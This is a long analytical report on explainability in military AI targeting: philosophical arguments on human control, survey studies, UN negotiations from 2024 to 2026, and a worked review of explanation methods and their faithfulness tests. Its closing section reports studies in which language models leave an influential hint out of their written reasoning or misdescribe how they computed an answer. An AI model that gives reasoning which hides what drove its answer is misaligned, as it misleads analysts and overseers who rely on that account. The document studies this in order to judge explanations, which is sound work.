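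This arrangement would keep much of the benefit of the more accurate system, but it requires officers to have time for a second look and to look for reasons against a strike as well as for it. If they only search for evidence that supports the software's suggestion, they will prevent few mistakes, even though they will be able to explain each one.

### When a person makes things worse

*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) applies the outcome argument to human control. She argues that whether a weapon works better with a person approving its targets is a question of fact, and that if it works better without one, safety cannot justify keeping the person there. Her examples include ship defences and CODE, an American project in which a group of drones shares information and searches an area under one person's supervision. The person draws the search area, confirms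 each target and approves the attack, but may be unable to follow why hundreds of drones are changing their behaviour.

Her point about safety is correct, but it doesn't show which weapons work better without a person. It also doesn't address other reasons for human control, such as dignity and responsibility, which need a separate argument. She doubts that these reasons require someone to confirm each target, because she sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and defining several within an area when the information is equally good. That comparison depends on the information staying equally good, which is less likely the longer a weapon searches.

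Davidovic's more original worry is that oversight can be an illusion even when operators have explanations and plenty of time. If operators in tests kept rejecting correct recommendations because something near the target looked like a school bus, the developers might remove that misleading detail from the display. The operators would then agree with the software more often, and the combined system would become more accurate, but partly because its developers had trained and steered people into agreeing.

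This example also shows a danger in putting accuracy first. In the tests, the object only looked like a school bus. If the army later meets a real one, the operators will no longer see the detail that would have made them stop. Developers can improve the average result by removing people's ability to catch a rare and terrible error. Davidovic wants armies to consider other safeguards rather than simply trust the software, and in some cases not to use AI at all, as with robots that would hunt people by facial recognition.

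Wood doubts the value of explanations in battle, but he likewise does not put accuracy above everything else. He thinks some opaque systems may be acceptable because of where militaries use them. In trials run by the Pentagon's research agency, AI pilots beat human pilots in several aspects of simulated dogfights. The AI pilots' choices are probably hard to explain, but a fight between jets has far fewer civilians to mistake for targets than a road does.

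Wood thinks soldiers need to be familiar with a system, as a handler is with a dog, more than they need to know the reasons for its decisions. But he still wants engineers to build in explanations as far as possible, for design and troubleshooting. His position therefore supports giving up explanations for soldiers much more than it supports buying a system that even its makers can't explain. It also depends on armies acting in good faith and setting their weapons to avoid false positives, even if they miss more real targets.

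### What people prefer

The public seems to lean towards accuracy when it has to choose between accuracy and explainability, at least for civilian uses of AI. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Representative samples in both countries considered twenty uses of AI, from reviewing parole to organising photographs. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of understanding the AI at about 3.7 on average, and higher when more was at stake. In an earlier study, ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only gave advice.

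People's answers changed when more explainability meant less accuracy. In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, people moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. They did so for five kinds of decision: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. Zero meant indifference and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 in the smaller study and −0.32 in the larger one. People favoured accuracy more when the stakes were higher, although this effect was extremely small in the larger study.

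The overall preference was also modest. Both averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, so many answers must have favoured explainability. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tilted the result by defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes. The ends of the slider were also unrealistic, since no real system is completely accurate. People choosing between 2 errors and 4 might have answered differently.

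When people have longer to think, the setting seems to matter more. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. They compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. The jurors preferred accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but in two scenarios outside healthcare they valued explainability at least as much, partly because they thought explanations help individuals and society learn and improve. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their answers are a reason not to assume that a preference about medicine extends to weapons.

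Research on soldiers has mostly focused on trust. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI, including its use, results and oversight, to see what made American service members willing to work with it. In similar research, American officers sometimes supported adopting AI they did not trust, and their trust depended partly on the type of oversight. Neither finding shows how many wrongful strikes service members would accept in exchange for an explanation.

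Nobody seems to have asked soldiers, or civilians who live near likely targets, to choose between accuracy and explainability. The two groups could well answer differently. An officer may want reasons because she will have to defend the strike, whereas a civilian lorry driver has more to gain from a lower error rate.

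## How states negotiated over human control and explainability, 2024 to 2026

The UN group on autonomous weapons also had to decide how much explainability to ask for, though it rarely discussed accuracy in that debate. Objectors mostly said that nobody had defined the word or that the law did not require it. "Explainability" was in the group's draft at the start of 2025, gone by the end of that year, back by the summer of 2026, and absent from the report the group adopted that September.

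The group's mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant settling what a document should contain before deciding whether it would be a binding treaty. Because the mandate required consensus, any of the Convention's 128 parties could block the result. Delegates met formally for ten days in each of the three years. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a single working draft, known as the rolling text, as the talks went on.

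### One clause through six texts

| Date | Text | Which of the four properties it named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 November 2024 | Rolling text | Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None |
| June and July 2026 | Rolling text, then draft report | All four, qualified by "adequately" |
| August 2026 | Chair's suggested changes | All four, without "adequately" |
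| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Predictability, reliability, traceability |
| 4–5 September 2026 | Final report | None |

Delegates discussed the first of these texts in March 2025. Article 36's comments for that meeting, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, counted the four properties among the core elements of meaningful control. The campaign group also complained that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a weapon and its likely effects in the place where they meant to use it. This gap mattered because a weapon that is explainable to the engineer who built it can still be unintelligible to the officer who launches it.

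The chair issued further versions in March and May 2025, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive of the talks kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December no longer contained the four words, but it still prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It called for states to use training and realistic testing to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects, and for "understandable human-machine interfaces". These provisions covered much of what predictability means without using the word, but they would have done little to help anyone learn why a weapon had selected a particular target.

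The words reappeared in the rolling text of 5 June 2026 and in the draft report that followed, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates to 7 July. In August the chair suggested dropping "adequately", which he thought ambiguous, and applying the clause to a weapon's effects as well as its operation. Both changes made the clause stricter, and the first reduced support for it.

### Why supporters wanted all four

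The main debate took place on 2 September, two days before the talks were due to end. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains an automatic transcript of the morning's speeches.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause. Another paragraph of the draft asked people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that they can do this only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do (predictability), and that their judgement means little unless the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Later paragraphs asked states to hold individuals accountable and investigate possible crimes. Pakistan said they could do neither after an attack without traceability and explainability. Removing the four properties would therefore undermine both the draft's rules on judgement and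 its rules on accountability.

The argument for predictability is very strong. A commander who can't foresee whether a weapon will attack lorries as well as rocket launchers can't judge whether it is lawful to send that weapon down a road full of lorries. The argument for explainability is weaker, since good records are often enough for an investigation.

Brazil divided the four properties in much the same way. It derived predictability and reliability from the existing duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and the other two from the need for accountability. Italy added that people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can find and correct its biases. The ICRC called the four properties a bridge to compliance with the law. Austria, Belgium, Chile and Ireland also wanted to keep them.

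Supporters defended explainability mainly as a help to investigators and developers. They said much less about the duty to verify a target before attacking it, the basis of Sullivan's legal case. This emphasis made sense for the group because its definition excluded decision-support systems, where someone can read an explanation before the strike.

### Definitions, law and absolute standards

Russia said it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to work on definitions, either separately or within the clause, but would not accept the terms without them. The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, but objected to treating predictability, traceability and explainability as absolute or uniform requirements while they had no agreed technical or legal definition.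 Its main concern was that the people in charge understood a system well enough to make informed decisions.

Russia had a point, because even delegations that liked the terms used them differently. Pakistan and the chair connected traceability with holding individuals accountable. That afternoon Britain said, according to a United Nations transcript, that specialists use the term to mean being able to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and that it does not generally refer to tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. Because this meaning is so close to explainability, Britain suggested keeping only "explainability".

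The clause was in a paragraph about ensuring that people understood these weapons, and the United States objected that the law of armed conflict contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It proposed that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and use it in compliance with the rules on attack. States would do this by testing the weapon's reliability. The American wording left out the other three properties.

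No rule expressly requires such understanding, but that doesn't settle what the group should recommend. Switzerland asked the next day how an attacker could estimate harm to civilians without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Ireland argued that existing law is a minimum that states can build on, and the ICRC agreed that the group's job was to add specific measures as well as restate general rules. Ireland and the ICRC both cited the Convention's amended protocol on mines, which restates the general law and then adds detailed requirements for mines and booby traps. Ireland also noted that many of the disputed paragraphs said only that states "should" do something. An objection that the clause misstated the law would have been much stronger if the clause had said "must".

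Turkey objected to the omission of "adequately". It said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems, and that without the qualifier the clause might require a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system, even one with a human operator. France wanted the qualifier restored for explainability too, arguing that full explainability may not always be possible or necessary for weapons that use machine learning. Australia proposed a useful standard of adequacy, namely enough predictability and explainability to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's functioning and effects within the law. By that standard, a munition searching for warships on an empty sea might need less explanation than one searching for launchers near a town.

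The draft required weapons to be explainable but did not state to whom. Britain wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use. That would include engineers, reviewers and commanders, but apparently not courts or the families of people killed by mistake. It was still the clearest proposal of the day on this question.

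China wanted to delete three of the four terms, arguing that international rules should not reach too far into states' domestic affairs. India could accept predictability and reliability, but said that explainability and traceability were not terms of the law of armed conflict and that it did not know what they would require of a weapon's designers. Israel also had serious concerns about explainability and traceability, and was wary of requiring predictable effects because this might suggest more certainty than the law demands.

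The positions of seven states on 2 September were roughly these:

| | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep, with "adequately" |
| Britain | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep | Fold into "explainable" | Keep, for decision-makers |
| India | Open to it, if reworded | Open to it, if reworded | Reservations | Reservations |
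| Israel | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Delete | Delete |
| China | Delete | No objection | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Leave out | Assess through testing | Leave out | Leave out |

None of the seven states opposed reliability. Ukraine, which has battlefield experience with these weapons, supported predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible user would want both. Restoring "adequately" would have satisfied Turkey, and Pakistan said the following day that it was not asking for absolute predictability and would consider a qualifier. Other states did not want the two terms at all, even with a qualifier.

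### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that removed the word "explainable". According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the clause's terms as agreed legal language, but said the clause was very important to many others, so he had tried to clarify what its terms required.

The United Nations transcript from that afternoon shows that, with explainability removed, states quickly turned to disputing the remaining terms. Turkey welcomed the return of "adequately" before "reliable" but wanted "predictable" qualified too. The United States preferred to delete the whole clause and said keeping its concepts would take quite a bit more work. Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable". Pakistan and Austria regretted the loss of explainability but were ready to adjust the language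 to save the other terms. Peru answered that if those terms were now in question, it would want explainability back.

With six more delegations waiting to speak, the chair set the clause aside for later. Panama had noted that about 25 hours remained.

The same afternoon, a speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions of all four terms. Traceability would mean recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and being able to reconstruct them. Reliability would be the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and predictability the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

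These definitions weaken the claim that nobody could say what the words meant. But the last one is loose enough that a treaty using it could count an opaque network as explainable, because someone could know a classifier's inputs, outputs and error rate without knowing why it produced any one output.

On 4 September the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the parties returned at 7.30 that evening. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, though its official date is the 4th. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement before the UN had made the text public. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains none of the four terms.

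The group dropped even reliability, which hardly anyone had opposed. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions, but it does not say who insisted on this cut. The American request to delete the whole clause is the most likely explanation, since the group needed American consent and reliability was in the same sentence as the disputed words.

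### What survived on understanding

The chair, In den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting later in September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood" in different circumstances. The December 2025 draft had asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". In den Bosch had explained on 3 September that the wording changed because states can hardly guarantee that someone understands a weapon, but they can make sure that it is possible to understand it.

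That is a reasonable point about drafting, but the new wording requires less. If a ministry has a thorough test report on a launcher classifier, the classifier's effects "can be understood", even if the officer who launches the weapon has never read the report. Training can give the officer that understanding, but the phrase alone doesn't require it.

The requirement also concerns what a weapon will do, not why it does it. An opaque network could satisfy it if trials had shown its error rate on desert roads, in snow and when targets are camouflaged. The draft that Article 36 criticised in 2025 named the four properties but did not clearly require users to understand the weapon. The final report calls for some understanding of the weapon's effects but drops the properties that supporters thought would make that understanding possible.

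The loss of predictability from the text matters less than it appears to, because nobody can understand a weapon's anticipated effects without being able to predict them at least roughly. The text has no similar substitute for explainability.

### How "human control" lost its adjective

The wording on control also changed, though less sharply. The November 2024 draft referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft reversed the order, requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep a weapon's use and effects within international law. During the last week, the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" described only the judgement.

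Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". Without it, "control" might include control by software. Greece also preferred the older wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, could accept the new phrase because the text made clear that people exercise the control. If the text does make that clear, the change probably matters little in law. Human Rights Watch itself later described the final report as affirming that human control and judgement are required.

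States disagreed even over prepositions. In August the chair had proposed training for those in the chain of command and for those "in control of" the weapons, because the people operating a system may differ from those in the wider chain of command. Israel wanted the "in" removed, partly because it might reopen the argument about human control.

A more substantial dispute concerned the words "as feasible", which the chair's draft of 3 September added to a paragraph on exercising judgement and control. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. In an intense battle, a commander might leave a weapon unsupervised on the grounds that supervising it was not feasible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots similarly worried that states could now read the draft's list of control measures as optional.

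The December draft had set out such measures. It said states should limit a weapon's targets, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or give it a way to destroy or disable itself. The chair said the final report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement. These measures may protect civilians more than the order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control" does, since a commander can follow them without settling what control means.

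### Other losses

The final report gives less detail about where and when its measures apply. Human Rights Watch says the report narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law. The chair describes the control requirement slightly more broadly, referring to international law applicable in armed conflict. Under either description, the report does little about a government that uses such weapons against its own people in peacetime.

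References to design and development were also removed. Russia had called the paragraph on them redundant, while Brazil argued that design was the most critical stage for ensuring that a weapon could later comply with the rest of the text. Brazil's view matters particularly for explainability, because an army can't easily make an opaque weapon explainable after buying it.

The reference to ethics was also removed. The December draft had asked for "due regard for ethical considerations". Canada objected that the law of armed conflict imposes no duty to consider ethics when operating a weapon, but it would have accepted the idea in a paragraph on guidance for personnel.

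The group also dropped a ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons with no lawful use. South Korea and others wanted exceptions for small quantities, like those in the December draft, so that armies could study such weapons and develop defences against them. The chair said that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

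Several delegations accepted these losses because the report was not a treaty. Ireland said that it regarded the list of elements as incomplete and that negotiators could add concepts later. The history of the clause gives this view some support, since the four words were gone from the text by December 2025 and returned within six months. But they returned to a chair's draft, which did not need anyone's consent, and every delegation would have to consent to including them in an agreed text.

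### The votes and the Review Conference

The report asked the Convention's Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how to continue the work. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported starting negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of the Convention's parties (70 of 128).

Austria told the preparatory meeting that only a mandate to negotiate, not another round of discussion, would solve the problems left over from the last week. Russia wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. Britain and China called for a new mandate that all parties could accept, but did not ask for a treaty.

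In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so a few opponents could not block the resolution, but Assembly resolutions do not create treaty obligations. The Review Conference in November required consensus. States there agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding.

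This is a modest advance on the previous mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. It falls well short of what Austria wanted, since two years of work could still end in a political declaration. If supporters of explainability try to restore the term, they will need the consent of the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which all resisted it in September. Russia's demand for a definition looks the easiest to meet. The American objection will be harder to meet, because supporters would have to show which existing rule an attacker cannot follow without an explanation.

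## How targeting models can be explained and whether the explanations are true

A rule that weapons must be explainable does little good unless engineers can explain them, and they have many methods for trying. Suppose the imaginary launcher classifier receives a photograph of a long vehicle parked on gravel, with a tube on its back and a shadow beside it, and gives "launcher" a score of 90%. Each method below would produce a different explanation of that score, and some of the explanations could be wrong.

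Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that separate software explains a network's output afterwards while the network stays opaque. With an interpretable model, by contrast, a person can follow the calculation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a deep network needs a simpler model to approximate it. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) defines an explanation's faithfulness as how closely its logic resembles the model's. It distinguishes faithfulness from justification, which gives people reasons to accept an output but may be unrelated to how the model reached it.

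| Method | Type | What a person sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient heat map | Post hoc | The photograph, with the most influential pixels lit up |
| LIME | Post hoc | A few patches of the photograph, with the rest in grey |
| Shapley values | Post hoc | A number of points for each part of the scene |
| Counterfactual | Post hoc | A similar photograph that gets a different label |
| Prototype model | Partly interpretable by design | Parts of the photograph next to the training pictures they resemble |
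| Concept bottleneck model | Partly interpretable by design | A list of features, such as "launch tube: 95%", and the sum that produces the label |

### Heat maps and patches

A gradient heat map requires the photograph and access to the inside of the network. To the network, the photograph is a list of numbers x, which give the brightness of each pixel, and the network turns them into a score f(x). For each pixel i, the method computes the gradient:

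Eᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel on the tube by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2. The software then colours the pixels with the largest gradients, so the operator might see the tube highlighted in red.

Gradients describe only tiny changes, which can be misleading. Once the tube has pushed the score close to its maximum, brightening one more pixel may hardly matter, so the map can leave the tube dark even though the label depends on it. A variant called integrated gradients starts from a blank image b, fades the photograph in, and adds up the gradients along the way:

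IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Another variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their maps. Grad-CAM uses gradients from one of the network's last layers and produces a coarser map.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, doesn't need access to the inside of the network. It divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, that predicts the score from which patches are visible. The best g is the one that minimises

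Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many patches. The operator sees the handful of patches with the largest weights.

To test LIME, Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME highlighted the patches of snow. Of 27 graduate students, 12 suggested snow as a possible cue before they saw these patches, and 25 did afterwards. This is encouraging because snow behind a wolf is the same kind of false cue as gravel under a launcher, but the experiment was small and the cue was easy to see. Ribeiro and his co-authors also note that patches can't express some cues, such as a photograph's overall tint, and that a simple sum may fit a complicated network badly even for images very close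 to the original.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are parts of the photograph, such as the vehicle, its shadow and the background. The software hides different combinations of them, for instance by covering them with random noise, and records the score each time. For the imaginary photograph, the scores might be:

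| Visible parts | Score for "launcher" |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| Vehicle | 40% |
| Shadow | 16% |
| Background | 34% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 60% |
| Vehicle and background | 76% |
| Shadow and background | 34% |
| All three | 90% |

The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of parts, v is the score, and the sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i. |S| is the number of parts in that set. The second bracket is what part i adds to the score when the parts in S are already visible. The first bracket gives each addition its weight, which is the share of all possible orders of revealing the parts in which S comes just before i.

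Revealing the background adds 24 points when nothing else is visible, 36 after the vehicle, 18 after the shadow, and 30 after both. With three parts, the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the background gets 8 + 6 + 3 + 10 = 27 points. The same calculation gives the vehicle 43 points and the shadow 10. The three values add up to 80 points, the difference between the empty picture and the full one. About a third of the credit goes to the gravel in the background, which would give an engineer good reason to worry.

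Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three reasonable conditions. The credits must add up to the output, a missing part must get no credit, and a part's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before. Computing the values exactly takes eight runs of the classifier for three parts but more than a billion for 30 patches, so in practice software estimates them from a sample. One way to do this is to run LIME with particular weights.

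Researchers have found much the same problem in real military classifiers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided radar images from a standard military collection into target, shadow and background, and used Shapley values to measure how much each region contributed to the classifications of eight networks. The networks labelled between 93% and 98% of the test images correctly, but the background contributed between 27% and 50%. The network with the highest test accuracy relied most on the background, and the target contributed only 27%. All the images showed flat grassland, but the vegetation differed slightly between target types in both the training and test images, so the test scores could not show whether the networks would fail elsewhere.

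Engineers can use such findings to improve a classifier. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a network trained to ignore the background, and the Shapley maps attribute most of the network's output to the target and its shadow.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* that the standard method for computing Shapley values assumes features are independent of one another, which can produce wrong explanations. In a radar image, a vehicle and its shadow are not independent. Hiding the vehicle but leaving its shadow creates a scene that no radar would record, and a network's score for an impossible scene may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

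### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the photograph that gets a different label. Given the original x, the software looks for the closest image x′ with a score f(x′) below the threshold for "launcher". The operator might see the same vehicle without its tube, which scores 30%. Another counterfactual might keep the tube but replace the gravel with tarmac, which lowers the score to 45%. This is lower than the 60% score when the background is hidden, because this classifier learned to associate tarmac with civilian lorries.

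An engineer can confirm that a counterfactual changes the label by running the classifier on it. But it can still mislead. Software that edits the ground in an image may also change the light, making it unclear which change mattered. The closest image that flips the label may differ only by specks too faint for a person to see. Counterfactuals can, however, reveal causes that heat maps miss. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that maps of important pixels can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric changes. If the launcher classifier depended on the angle of the tube, a picture of the tube at another angle would reveal this, while a heat map would only highlight the tube.

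Prototype models classify a new photograph by comparing parts of it with small patches stored from training pictures. The network scores how closely each pair matches, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose the tube matches a stored launch tube at 0.9 with a weight of 4, and the cab matches a stored cab at 0.5 with a weight of 2. The total for "launcher" is 4.6, and if "civilian lorry" gets only 1.2, the label is "launcher". The operator sees the matching pairs side by side. Software can also find similar training pictures after an opaque network has produced its label, but this explanation is post hoc, and the network may never have used the comparison.

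A concept bottleneck model converts the photograph into scores for a short list of features that people have named, then computes the label from those scores alone. For example, it might score "launch tube" at 0.95, "four or more axles" at 0.90 and "open cargo bed" at 0.10. With weights of 6, 2 and −3, the total is 5.7 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 7.2, above a hypothetical threshold of 5. An analyst who sees that the "tube" is a rolled tarpaulin can set that score to zero, which lowers the total to 1.5 and changes the label. None of the post hoc methods lets her correct the model's reasoning this way.

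These two designs are only partly interpretable, because anyone can check the final sum, but a neural network still measures the matches or detects the features. If every launcher in the training photographs stood on gravel, the network might detect "launch tube" partly from the gravel, and the list of features would not show it.

### Testing the heat maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heat map depends on the model it is supposed to explain. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing the network learned is left. A faithful map should change a great deal. The second compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, which it had to memorise.

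Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of their values changed almost immediately, but a person could still make out the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network. A launcher has long, straight edges, so a map that traced edges would highlight its tube whatever the classifier had learned.

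*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a map can pass the tests because it depends on the model and still be uninformative. The tests may also be too harsh on some methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites research showing that maps can remain deceptively similar after randomisation because some of the input's structure survives it.

A newer experiment is closer to the gravel problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. For the first group, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. For the second group, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. The third group never saw it in training. The first group came to rely on the watermark. These networks had a 92% chance of ranking a random dog picture as more likely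 to show a dog than a random cat picture when the watermark was still a clue, but a 79% chance when it appeared equally often on both animals.

Clark and colleagues then made heat maps with five popular methods, including integrated gradients. In all three groups, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue or a useless mark in training explained only 2% to 3%. Engineers using such a map to look for the gravel problem might therefore see the gravel highlighted even for a classifier without that problem. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, one of the methods that passed the 2018 tests.

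To find a flaw using explanations, engineers also have to know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to rely on false cues such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Heat maps revealed the tag if the tester already suspected it and examined pictures that contained it. They were much less useful when the cue was a blurred background, could not reliably reveal cues that nobody suspected, and sometimes raised false alarms about sound models. This seriously weakens the argument that explanations will help testers find problems they hadn't thought of.

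Another way to test a map is to delete the parts it highlights. If those parts matter, the network's confidence should fall quickly. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods this way on breast scans. When they removed patches from the network's calculation, confidence during the deletion averaged 0.34 for the two best methods, including Grad-CAM, and 0.51 for patches removed in random order. When they painted the patches black instead, the best method (0.346) barely beat random order (0.355), probably because the black squares confused the network wherever they were.

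So a ministry can't rely on a supplier's word that its heat maps passed a faithfulness test, because the result may depend on how the supplier hid the patches. It also can't judge by how the maps look, because in the malignant cases most of the methods that explained a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed considerably. Grad-CAM has the best record in these studies, but neither the 2018 tests nor the breast scans involved military targets.

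LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals work by running the model on altered pictures, so their explanations are less likely to be entirely unrelated to the model. If they fail, the more likely reason is that the altered pictures are unrealistic. A trial with a real launcher on tarmac avoids that weakness.

### Written reasoning from language models

Armies now use language models to help process intelligence, and many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose an analyst gives such a model twelve reports about a vehicle in a farmyard, and in one of them a colonel remarks that it is probably a launcher. The model writes half a page about the vehicle's length and tyre tracks and concludes that it is a launcher. If the colonel's remark decided the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the analyst will think the conclusion came from the physical evidence.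 The colonel may then read the output as independent confirmation of his guess.

Researchers measure such omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In an early study, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an analyst shouldn't take detail as a sign that nothing was left out.

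Both models are now old, and later results vary much more. Young tested twelve models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The reasoning acknowledged hints in the form of a user's opinion, which most resemble the colonel's remark, only 53.9% of the time.

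Young also searched the text for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of the final answers. An analyst who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the notes would have revealed. Users of some commercial models see only a summary of the notes, which makes such influences harder to check for. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

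*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends written reasoning by arguing that some chains of thought are incomplete rather than false. When its researchers drew sixteen chains for each question, one small model's score for acknowledging a professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. Two other models stayed below 50%, and the extra chains made little difference for other kinds of hint. The distinction between incomplete and false is fair, but an incomplete chain that leaves out the colonel still misleads an analyst, who normally reads only one.

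Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for this, along with evidence that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. A model that has to combine times and distances from twelve reports probably depends on its written steps. One that recognises a familiar type of vehicle from a description may not need any, and the reasons it writes could play no part in its answer.

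A model can also describe its own method wrongly even when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal calculations found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used models' written reasoning. Of the 37 about autonomous systems, 14 treated that reasoning as a true account of how the model worked.

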